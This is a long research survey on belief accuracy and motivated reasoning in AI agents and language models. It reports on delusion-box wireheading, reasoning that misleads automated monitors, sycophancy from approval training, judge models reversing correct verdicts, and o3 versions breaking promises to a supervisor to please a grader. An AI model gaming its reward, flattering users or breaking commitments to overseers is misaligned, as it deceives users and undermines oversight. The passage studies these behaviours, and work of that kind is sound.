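The goal-seeking agent will use the box at a much lower credence. Each extra step halves the value of reaching its goal. If reaching the goal takes ten steps in reality but only three with faked observations, the agent will use the box once its credence is above 1/128.

The prediction-seeking agent can program the box to show the same thing forever, so that its predictions are always right. Rewarding an agent for accuracy therefore does not guarantee that it will learn about the world, because it may make its observations easier to predict instead. Emily could do something similar in Greaves's garden example, where denying one obvious truth would make ten other children's behaviour certain.

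None of these agents needs a false belief. The reinforcement-learning agent knows why its reward is so high, and it can leave the rest of its observations unaltered. The other two deliberately blind themselves by replacing what they would have seen. Blindness is dangerous if something in the environment can destroy or reprogram the agent. Ring and Orseau suggest that a reinforcement-learning agent facing such a threat would behave as if its only aim were to survive. A prediction-seeking agent would have to choose between watching for threats and avoiding the prediction errors that come with observing an unpredictable world.

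The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the delusion box, because observations it makes up cannot tell it anything about the world outside. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that versions of this agent that seek unpredictable observations get distracted by noise. Such an agent could watch tosses of a fair coin forever, since each one is unpredictable, and learn nothing more once it knew the coin was fair. A delusion box that produced random noise would be just as attractive. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that a knowledge-seeking agent may prefer real observations if the box cannot generate such noise and the agent cannot already predict its environment.

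Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" rather than theorems, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) notes that their arguments are not complete proofs. Hibbard's solution is to define what an agent wants in terms of its model of the world rather than its observations. An agent that wants a clean room would then predict that faking a picture of a clean room leaves the real room dirty, so it would gain nothing from the delusion box.

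Hibbard's solution works only if the agent's model is accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair. The solution also makes it more important to keep reward from training the model. If it did, the agent could satisfy itself by coming to believe that the room was clean.

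### Wrong models that lead to the right choices

A small model cannot represent everything, and if it is trained only for accuracy, it may use its capacity on details that never affect a decision. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) propose training the model to be accurate only about what the agent needs for planning.

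A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function v gives each state of the world a number for how good it is to be there. To evaluate a policy in state s, a planner calculates

E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)].

A is the action the policy chooses, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state and γ is the discount on the future. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if this calculation always gives the same result with both.

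For example, a courier is considering a shortcut that makes half of deliveries early and half late. The customer pays 10 for an early delivery, 5 for one that is on time and nothing for a late one. The courier wrongly thinks the shortcut always gets a parcel there on time. The average payment is 5 both in reality and under the courier's model, so the mistake does not affect the choice between the shortcut and any other route. The same is true of any model in which early and late deliveries are equally likely.

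A second customer pays 10 if a delivery is exactly on time and nothing otherwise. The courier expects 10 from taking the shortcut but gets nothing. Only the true model is good enough for both customers.

Grimm and colleagues prove in general that adding policies or value functions can only reduce the set of adequate models, and that with enough of them only the true model is left. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, if the policies cover every action and there are k independent value functions, a model can still get at most 20 × (100 − 5k) quantities wrong independently. That is 1,500 quantities for 5 functions, 500 for 15 and zero for 20.

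In their experiments, Grimm and colleagues limited the size of the models and had agents use them to plan in simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained for accuracy, especially when the limits were tight. The researchers think the same principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise says that a world model need only capture what is relevant to its purpose.

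The courier is right about how much the shortcut is worth, so the error is not wishful thinking. Training for usefulness can therefore produce false beliefs that are not flattering.

### Models that are usefully optimistic

A different training method does produce optimism. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and the policy together, with a single objective that favours imagined sequences of events that are both realistic and highly rewarded. If a sequence τ has a true probability of p(τ) and a total reward of R(τ), the best model under this objective gives it a probability of

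q(τ) = p(τ)R(τ) / Σ p(τ′)R(τ′),

where the sum runs over all possible sequences.

Suppose an attempt is equally likely to succeed, for a reward of 4, or fail, for a reward of 1. The model gives success a probability of 2/2.5, or 0.8. The odds of success rise from 1:1 to 4:1, as if the payoff were evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Mayraz modelled wishful thinking in people the same way. As in Brunnermeier and Parker's model, impossible events keep a probability of zero, so the best model is accurate if the environment involves no chance.

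An agent that trusted this model would expect an average reward of 3.4, when the true average is 2.5. Eysenbach and colleagues prevent this by adding log(p/q) to the logarithm of the reward, which penalises events that the model makes too likely. Success then scores log 4 + log(0.5/0.8), and failure scores log 1 + log(0.5/0.2). Both equal log 2.5, the logarithm of the true average. They also prove that, in general, their objective never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return, so the agent does not overestimate what its policy will earn even though its model makes success too likely.

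The researchers tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid where random drift pushed the agent in every direction equally often. In the learned model, the drift pushed the agent towards the goal. The agent learned the task faster than a standard agent that had the correct model, probably because practising in an easier world let it find the reward sooner. When they reused the optimistic model for other tasks on the grid, it sped up learning on difficult, similar tasks and did not slow learning on dissimilar ones.

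An earlier method without the logarithmic correction led the agent to prefer a state with a slightly higher reward, although wind blew it out of that state half the time and it earned less overall.

The results with simulated robots are harder to interpret. In one learned model, a puck moved towards the robot's arm before the arm touched it. But Eysenbach and colleagues dropped the correction from the policy's objective in these tasks because it discouraged exploration. The simplified method performed about as well as a leading accuracy-trained method on three locomotion tasks and better on four manipulation tasks. The researchers think the improvement probably came from a more accurate model, so it is not good evidence that optimism helped.

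### Why broad competence requires accuracy

These results leave open how far a capable agent's model can depart from the truth, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit. The proof covers environments with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

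If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, anyone who can observe how the agent pursues different goals can estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate δ of 10%, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,001 steps.

In the proof, the agent places bets. For example, it might have to press a button ten times, where each press has a 30% chance of opening a door. Before pressing, it must bet that the door will open either at most k times or more than k times. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A competent agent will therefore bet on "more" when k is two and on "at most" when k is three, and this switch reveals that the door opens about 30% of the time.

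An optimist who thinks the door opens half the time will make serious betting mistakes. When k is four, the optimist bets on more than four openings and wins 15% of the time, while the opposite bet would win 85%.

Goals that depend only on the next step do not have this effect. To open the door with a single press, an agent has to know which button is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at all such goals without its choices revealing anything definite about the probabilities.

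Even agents with long-term goals can be badly wrong about rare events. With 101 steps and the same failure rate, the formula allows an error of almost 0.005 for a probability of 0.001. An agent could therefore treat a rare disaster as impossible or as more than five times as likely as it is.

Richens and colleagues also trained agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to pursue longer goals.

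The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. It does not show that the agent plans with that information or believes it in any richer sense, and it does not guarantee that training for reward will produce an accurate model. An agent could learn not to see lions, but it would not be competent at goals that involve getting past them.

### Later results and limits

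Other theorems make similar claims under different conditions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. It also describes a 2024 result by Richens and Tom Everitt that agents that can cope with many changes to their environment must have learned roughly what causes what.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot always see which state they are in. This version still defines success by the real state of the world. Cifuentes points out that if success depended only on what the agent observed, an optimal agent might not need to know the world at all. The goals of Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent depend only on its observations, so it can achieve them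 by using the delusion box.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows that agents need only do well on average across a set of tasks, not on every one. He also shows that an agent can make the right simple bets despite large errors in its probabilities. An agent that gives an event a probability of 0.6 when the true probability is 0.9 will still bet that it happens. The error matters only when the agent must choose between that bet and, say, a lottery with a 70% chance of winning, because it will wrongly choose the lottery. Nayebi concludes that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

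Real agents are also good at some things and bad at others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any failure rate below 100%, an imperfect agent of a common type will exceed it on some sufficiently long goal. Their guarantee that an agent's world model is accurate therefore covers only the parts of an environment that the agent handles well. In a simulated maze with 625 positions, they placed a key and a door where an agent's model passed their test, and a pen and paper where it failed. The agent took near-optimal routes to the key and the door but often went round in circles when its task was to write on the paper. The test requires the true probabilities, or good estimates of them, so it is most practical in simulations.

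### Narrow and varied goals

Each new value function in Grimm and colleagues' results, like each new goal in Richens and colleagues' theorem, can expose an error that the others missed. With one customer, the courier could hold a completely false belief about the shortcut without doing worse, but a second customer made that belief harmful. Eysenbach and colleagues' optimistic model still worked on the new grid tasks because those tasks did not require knowing exactly how often the drift went each way. An agent using that model would have lost if it had to bet on the drift's direction.

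A generally competent agent can still have inaccurate beliefs about some subjects. Joshi's voter, Susan, can be realistic about flooding when she buys a house and still be wrong about climate policy. The theorems also cover only what an agent's choices reveal. If other people reward an agent for what it says, it could act on an accurate model and still describe the world falsely.

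## Tests of belief updating in language models

A large language model learns to continue text by training on a large body of writing. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant, a stage called post-training. In most tests of how these models update their beliefs, researchers add evidence to the prompt, the text the model responds to, and see how its answers change, without altering the model itself.

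### What counts as a model's belief

Researchers can test what a model believes by asking it for a probability or by giving it a choice, and the two results may disagree. A model might put the chance that a patient has kidney disease at 60% but turn down a bet that wins 2 if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise. At 60%, the bet is worth 0.8 on average, so either the stated probability or the choice fails to reflect the model's belief, or the model has no single belief.

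Measuring a model's internal beliefs is harder. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, so researchers can measure how strongly it favours answering "a" over "b". But this probability may not match the confidence the model states, and neither necessarily matches any internal representation of the patient's condition. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, call measuring internal belief an open research problem.

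Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether it is useful to say that models have beliefs. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 patients who might have kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked the model to decide whether to order a test or accept a bet. The researchers used some of the answers to infer a single credence for each patient, then used it to predict the other answers. They did the same for games of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and for forecasts of social science experiments.

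For the most capable models, a single inferred credence predicted the model's other answers well. Given two cases, it correctly predicted which would get the higher answer about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less consistent. Stated probabilities were also a fairly good guide to the inferred credence, especially in capable models. But the test measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that overestimated every patient's risk in the same way would pass.

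Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's credence can change considerably during its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The same model may therefore have different beliefs in two conversations.

### Learning from wins and losses

In an early test, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues gave Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, the slot machine problem from the bandit simulations (*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, 2024). The model chose between pairs of machines, and each prompt listed the results so far. The researchers then found the learning rates that best explained its choices.

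The learning rate was 0.87 after better-than-expected results and 0.10 after worse-than-expected ones. With these rates, the model's estimate for a machine that pays out half the time would end up at about 0.9. When the prompt also gave the result of the machine the model had not chosen, worse-than-expected results for that machine had more effect than better-than-expected ones, as they do in people. When the prompt said that someone else had played, good and bad results had about the same effect.

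The model could have picked up this pattern from human writing, but the pattern can also arise without it. Schubert and colleagues trained small neural networks from scratch on these games, using only reward, and found the same three patterns. They suggest the asymmetry may be a good strategy for earning reward.

Godara found that an unbiased learner with a falling learning rate can look biased, which is a problem for this explanation. Schubert and colleagues themselves note that this kind of training produces nearly Bayesian agents, so the small networks may not have had biased estimates. A habit of repeating choices could also explain some of Claude's behaviour. Even if Claude's estimates were biased, the bias earned the model nothing because the winnings were imaginary.

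### Stubbornness and giving way

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as which of two latitudes is correct for a city. They then gave the model advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The researchers showed the model its first answer in some trials and hid it in others.

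Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. The visible answer added no information about the city, since the same model had produced it from the same question.

Yet models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. If the adviser agrees, its confidence should rise to 90%. Kumaran and colleagues compared the models with this standard and found that they overreacted to disagreement much more than to agreement.

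A bias towards the model's own opinion does not fully explain this, since disagreement can easily overcome that bias. It is also not obviously an attempt to please the user, because the advice came from another model. Post-training might have taught models both to be consistent and to accept correction, but the experiment did not test where either tendency came from.

### The Martingale Score

A model can also become more committed to an opinion just by reasoning about it. As with the farmer checking for rain, a Bayesian's possible future credences average out to the current one. This is the martingale property. If claims that a model initially gives a probability of 0.7 end up at 0.8 on average, the direction of its revisions is predictable, which violates this property.

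He and colleagues measure this by fitting a straight line:

change in belief = M × prior belief + constant.

The Martingale Score, M, is the slope of the change in belief against the prior. Suppose probabilities that start at 0.7 rise to 0.8 on average, and those that start at 0.3 fall to 0.2. The average changes, +0.1 and −0.1, differ by 0.2, and the priors differ by 0.4, so M is 0.5. A Bayesian should score zero. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

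The tests covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and used forecasting questions, controversial opinions from an online forum and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. A separate model scored how strongly each step of the reasoning supported the claim. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions gave positive scores.

The average score per step was 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. These small drifts could add up. If a score of 0.10 applied at each of five steps, and beliefs drifted away from 0.5, a belief of 0.7 would rise to about 0.82 and one of 0.3 would fall to about 0.18. Telling models to think critically barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 compared with 0.075 without instructions. When a model debated a copy of itself about a forecast, however, none of the 18 scores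 differed significantly from zero.

A positive score can also reflect excessive caution in a model's initial estimates rather than entrenchment. If events that a model initially rates at 0.7 happen 80% of the time, good reasoning should raise those estimates on average. But in forecasting, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions, which suggests that the drift was often harmful. He and colleagues did not establish the same relationship for decisions about papers.

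This kind of entrenchment does not help a user who wants an accurate forecast. It may come from human writing, where people often state an opinion and then argue for it. He and colleagues did not compare models before and after post-training, so they cannot say how much pre-training and post-training each contribute.

### Optimism or overestimating whatever is asked

In *OptimismBench* (2026), Cho and Koshiyama do compare these stages. They gave models 60 short scenarios, such as someone taking an exam, and asked separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure, each from 0 to 100. The two should add up to 100. They score a model by

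skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

averaged over the scenarios. They call a positive skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. By this measure, 14 of the 16 models were optimistic, with scores from 4.2 to 16.6. The exceptions were two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7.

The formula does not measure optimism, because it is equivalent to adding the two probabilities and subtracting 100, so swapping them does not change the score. A model that gives success 70% and failure 50% scores 20, and so does a pessimistic model that gives success 50% and failure 70%. An optimistic model that gives success 70% and failure 30% scores zero.

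GPT-5.4-mini, for example, scored 13.1 because its estimates averaged 57.3% for success and 55.8% for failure. Its answers about failure imply a 44.2% chance of success, and averaging this with 57.3% gives about 51%, which is hardly optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama say that this model inflates both estimates. The test therefore shows that most of the models overestimate whichever outcome the question mentions, not that they are optimistic.

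Cho and Koshiyama tested 11 models before and after post-training. Post-training lowered the scores of all five Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised those of all four Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. Human writing alone therefore cannot explain the final scores, although some models already had large positive or negative scores before post-training.

Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Llama's training gave more weight to helpfulness and Qwen's to truthfulness. If so, a habit of affirming whatever the user asks about may have earned reward, or it may be a side effect of training for something else. They have not tested this. The habit depends on the task. In a small trial that asked how strongly models recommended acting and not acting, the two ratings added up to less than 100 on average for six of seven models.

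When a scenario stated the probability, the models repeated it and their scores were zero. The tendency appeared only when they had to estimate the probability themselves, and a user has no reason to want it in those estimates.

### Good and bad news about patients

Sharot's group found that people responded more to good news than to bad news about their own risks. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence evolves*, found that a model assessing other people's risks responded more to bad news. Using the records of 2,000 intensive care patients, they asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to estimate the chance that each patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They kept the model's earlier estimate fixed and added new evidence that the patient's breathing was getting worse or better.

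| Strength of evidence | Rise after worsening | Fall after improvement | Difference | Difference as a share of available room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 16.4 points | 11.7 points | 4.8 points | −0.03 |
| Moderate | 30.9 points | 18.7 points | 12.1 points | 0.06 |
| Strong | 45.2 points | 25.6 points | 19.7 points | 0.16 |

An estimate of 30% can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30, and the last column corrects for this. After the correction, the model responded slightly more to improvement than to deterioration when the evidence was weak, but still responded more to deterioration when the evidence was moderate or strong.

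Neither measure compares the model with Bayes' rule. If an unbiased doctor puts the probability of a bad outcome at 30%, evidence that triples the odds would raise that estimate by 26 points, to 56%, and evidence that divides the odds by three would lower it by 17.5 points, to 12.5%. The raw difference makes the doctor look biased towards bad news, because the rise is larger. The corrected measure makes the doctor look biased towards good news, because the rise covers only 38% of the distance to 100%, while the fall covers 58% of the distance to 0%.

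This makes one of Zeng and Zhang's results more persuasive. With strong evidence, the corrected asymmetry towards bad news was largest, at 0.32, for patients whose earlier estimates were lowest. An unbiased doctor would show the opposite pattern for these patients. The model therefore probably overreacts to strong bad news, if the matched changes were equally informative. They may not have been, since a fall in a patient's oxygen level could be more informative than a rise of the same size.

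The model also relied heavily on earlier estimates. When Zeng and Zhang raised a made-up earlier estimate from 10% to 90% and left the current evidence unchanged, the model's new estimate rose by 26 points. Using an earlier estimate can be reasonable, because it may contain information missing from the current data. But when they gave the model its own real earlier estimates, its predictions became less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in only 30%. Average errors also increased in the seven other models they tested this way.

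Missing a deterioration can be fatal, but doctors, like the animal that overestimates snakes, can allow for the danger by acting at a lower level of risk instead of overestimating it. If they already do so, an inflated estimate counts the danger twice. The experiment did not vary the harm from a missed deterioration, so it cannot show that this harm shaped the model's response. The model may have overreacted to bad news just because medical writing focuses more on patients who get worse. The test is also a limited guide to stronger models, because Qwen3-8B was only slightly better than chance at predicting which patients would need a ventilator.

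### Political reasoning with and without a persona

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) used language models to repeat four political experiments originally run on 8,558 people. One experiment asked people for their opinion of an energy law and told some of them that they would later have to justify their party affiliation. That warning made them agree more with their party. Other experiments varied whether people read politicised claims about technologies such as fracking, or heard that the parties were sharply divided.

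Pate and colleagues gave the same material to ten models and compared the models' average answers in each condition with people's. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means that models and people ranked the conditions in the same order and 0 means no relationship. The highest result was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in the energy experiment. Most were much lower, and some were negative. Many models declined to answer, and only three gave enough answers to be included in all four comparisons.

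The researchers use "base" to mean models without an assigned persona, not models that skipped post-training. Telling a Democrat to prepare to defend being a Democrat gives them a reason to side with the party. A model without a persona has no party to defend, so the same instruction may not give it a directional goal. The result shows that these prompts do not make models behave like the people in the studies, but not that models never reason towards a preferred conclusion.

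Giving models personas has produced mixed results. When Pate and colleagues gave models the age, party, income and other details of typical participants, the models' answers still did not follow the human pattern. But they tried this with only one of the four studies, on fracking and carbon nanotubes. They cite Saloni Dash and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that models with assigned personas did show human-like motivated reasoning.

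*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models also did well at standing in for people with particular political affiliations. It compared how an experimental treatment changed people's and models' ratings of different headlines. The changes in people's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with those of GPT 5.2 and 0.72 with those of a Llama model, although the models were less accurate on the sizes of the changes.

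A model playing a Republican may only be predicting what a Republican would say. Its answers would then reflect the interests of the people whose writing it imitates, and need not serve any interests of its own. Smolin and Wilder's method could help test this. If a persona changes a model's stated opinion but not how it bets, the model is probably just playing a part.

### Models that judge other models

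Developers increasingly use one model to judge the work of another. The judge often has tools, so it can run code or search a database before deciding whether the work succeeded. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), Brown, Pahwa and colleagues tested whether a misleading note could still change the judge's verdict.

Each judge assessed the same work three times, and the majority verdict counted. The judges then repeated the process with a note saying that an expert had confidently reached the opposite conclusion. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied, but still failed the work because the expert had. Even a note whose author admitted only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

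Some deference to an expert is reasonable. If a judge is 80% sure that the work succeeded and an expert who is right 90% of the time disagrees, the judge's credence should fall to 31%, and it should change its verdict. If the judge starts out 95% sure, its credence should fall only to 68%, and it should keep its verdict. A judge that has counted all 200 rows should be even more confident. Brown and colleagues did not measure the judges' confidence, so we cannot tell how many of the reversals were unreasonable.

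Three other models classified the reversals. In 67% of the harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, the judge investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note. The other judges more often stopped investigating too soon or invented evidence. The two Claude judges also made somewhat more reversals when they investigated for longer, though they may have investigated longer because the case was difficult.

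Most of the Claude reversals look more like deference to authority than like confirmation bias, the term Brown and colleagues use, because the judge did not start with the opinion it ended up favouring. A note that said the work contained a particular kind of error had much more effect than one that asked the judge to check for it. On four of the five sets of tasks, judges were also more easily persuaded to fail good work than to pass bad work.

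When Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as a judge, a warning not to trust earlier reviews reduced how often it reversed correct verdicts from 18% to 5%. But the warning also made it less likely to accept useful corrections. A note that happened to be right corrected 30% of the judge's mistakes without the warning and 12% with it.

The harmful reversals don't help developers who want an accurate check on another model's work. The judges may have learned to defer to confident people because doing so earned approval during post-training. If so, the habit served the training objective, even though it now produces mistakes. Testing that explanation would require training models that differ only in their rewards.

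## Training experiments that produce motivated reasoning in language models

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested whether reward biases a model's reasoning. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to make opposite choices, then gave each copy instructions that conflicted with its training.

### Rewarding a choice and then forbidding it

Howe and Carroll trained a language model on questions that offered a choice between an immediate payoff and a larger one later. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, each with some reasoning followed by a recommendation. A response scored 1 if it recommended the immediate payoff and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for the wrong format. Training then made responses like the best of the 16 more likely and responses like the worst less likely. They repeated this for ten rounds. They also trained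 a second copy to recommend the later payoff, a third to prefer safe options, a fourth to prefer risky ones, and a fifth to comply with harmful requests.

Throughout training, the researchers tested each copy of the model on about 60 new questions, this time adding a list of principles that required the opposite of what they had rewarded. As training went on, the copies followed the principles less and reinterpreted them more to fit the rewarded choice. In one case, the principles required choosing the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate payoff and dismissed the later one, saying "I may not even need it in a year".

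A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), based on signs such as vague statements and leaps in logic. Its ratings rose over training in all five settings. One of the researchers also rated 50 responses from the eighth round of the immediate-payoff copy, matching the model's rating exactly in 27 cases and coming within one point in 46. The reasoning could also mislead automated monitors, since a small model that caught a violation when shown only the answer sometimes approved the answer after reading the reasoning.

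Because the copies started out identical and learned to justify opposite choices, the reward must have caused the difference between them. But training did not reward the excuses themselves, since the principles that the models misread appeared only in the tests. The excuses seem to be a side effect of asking a model to justify a choice it was trained to make. Kunda's participants similarly needed a respectable case for the conclusion they wanted.

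The test format encouraged this by prompting the model to judge which option was correct before going through the principles. When Howe and Carroll simply told the model to follow the principles, it complied more often, although compliance still fell during training in most settings.

It is also hard to tell how much the ratings depended on the model's choices rather than its reasoning. The ratings rose as compliance fell, and the judge could see the principles, so it may have rated some reasoning as motivated just because it reached the forbidden conclusion. A human rater could make the same mistake, so agreement between the human and the judge does not rule this out. Comparing these cases with reasoning that reached the forbidden answer through an ordinary error would help. Howe and Carroll also studied only one model and ran each experiment once, so they could not estimate how much the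 results would vary.

### Signals before and after the reasoning

If the choice comes first and the reasons follow, there may be signs of the choice inside the model before it writes any reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for such signs in three small models. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that an expert favours answer B, and sorted the responses into three main groups:

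- In a motivated case, the model gives another answer without the hint but switches to B with it.
- In a resistant case, the model gives another answer without the hint and keeps it.
- In an aligned case, the model answers B both times.

The researchers then trained probes, small programs that predict the type of case from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They left out responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint. Given a random motivated case and a random case of another kind, the probes picked out the motivated one 65% to 82% of the time, using activations from before the model had written any reasoning. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

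Motivated and aligned cases are hard to tell apart from the text, because the model gives the hinted answer in both. On this narrower task, probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading all of it. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, though by less for the Llama model.

In one model, Qwen3-8B, the researchers also tracked how well a probe could identify the hinted answer as the reasoning progressed. In one layer, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start, fell to near the 25% expected from guessing, and returned to 95% by the end. The model may have come back to the hint as it prepared to answer. But probes could also identify the hinted answer at the end when the model had rejected it, so the probe's accuracy at the end does not show that the hint determined the answer.

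Switching to the hinted answer can be reasonable, since an expert's opinion is evidence. When it is, the fault lies in the written reasoning, which doesn't mention the expert. The early signal that a probe detects also may not be a decision to switch. A model that is unsure of its answer is easier to sway, so a probe could predict many switches just by detecting uncertainty.

Changing the activations is a stronger test than reading them. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examines models' decisions about whether to use a software tool. Probes could often predict these decisions before the reasoning began. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the opposite decision, the model's behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new decision.

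Other models seem to decide later. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a probe of early activations predicted answers much less accurately in GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, than in models without such training. The probe did well on only one set of questions, and even there, altering the activations hardly changed the answers, so a signal can predict an answer without controlling it. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that decides whether to intervene in a situation. With the model's reasoning switched off, a probe could predict the decision almost perfectly from the start. With reasoning on, the probe did little better than a prediction from the text alone until near the end, when its score rose to about 98%.

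None of these studies examined the internal computations of Howe and Carroll's trained copies. The copies may have made a choice before reasoning, or the trained preference may have biased each step of the reasoning that led to a choice, which is the process Kunda's theory describes.

### Training for approval

Developers often train language models on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. They first train a reward model to predict these judgments, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This training is the closest counterpart to the social rewards people get for their beliefs.

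Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such training makes a model agree more with users' mistakes. In the idealised version, each response ends up with a probability proportional to

old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, and agreeing always earns 1 more than correcting the mistake. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.7, and the model agrees 40% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 65% of the time. The reward acts on the odds just as a wish does in Mayraz's model of wishful thinking. But these are the odds that the model writes something, which need not match the odds that it treats the claim as true.

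Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several ordinary responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Training for approval can therefore make a model more truthful where people prefer to be corrected. Where people prefer the agreeable answer, they may do so because they share the user's mistake.

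*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak preference for agreement in three large collections of human judgments. People preferred the more agreeable of two responses more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The difference was often largest when the user was right.

The instructions given to automated judges can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning agreement. The rules for supportiveness still favoured responses that "validate their views". The researchers trained some copies of a small Llama model with rules that emphasised one of 20 such qualities, and other copies with rules that favoured its opposite. The first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time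 and the second 36.9%, compared with 37.9% for a copy trained with neutral rules. The gap between the two groups grew steadily during training. However, the researchers had picked these qualities because they were likely to encourage agreement, and 20 qualities chosen at random had mixed effects.

Describing the user had a larger effect, without any further training. Across 14 models, putting a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points, and by as much as 21 points in one model. A profile of someone else made little difference. The models seem to have fitted their answers to the user, since the user's identity should not have mattered much if they had simply held false beliefs about the questions.

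### Beliefs about the grader

A model that does what its developers want may be following their wishes or pursuing a high score. Both motives lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work in training, rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two motives by changing what models believed about the grader.

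Researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents implying that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while the company's leaders want honesty. A second copy read documents with the two preferences reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the models could not learn the behaviour by imitation. The two parties' preferences had to conflict because a model that learned only that the grader liked something might assume that the leaders liked it too.

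The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it. They applied the method to an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
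|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Similar differences appeared when the documents were about trivial coding style choices. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, company leaders and an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

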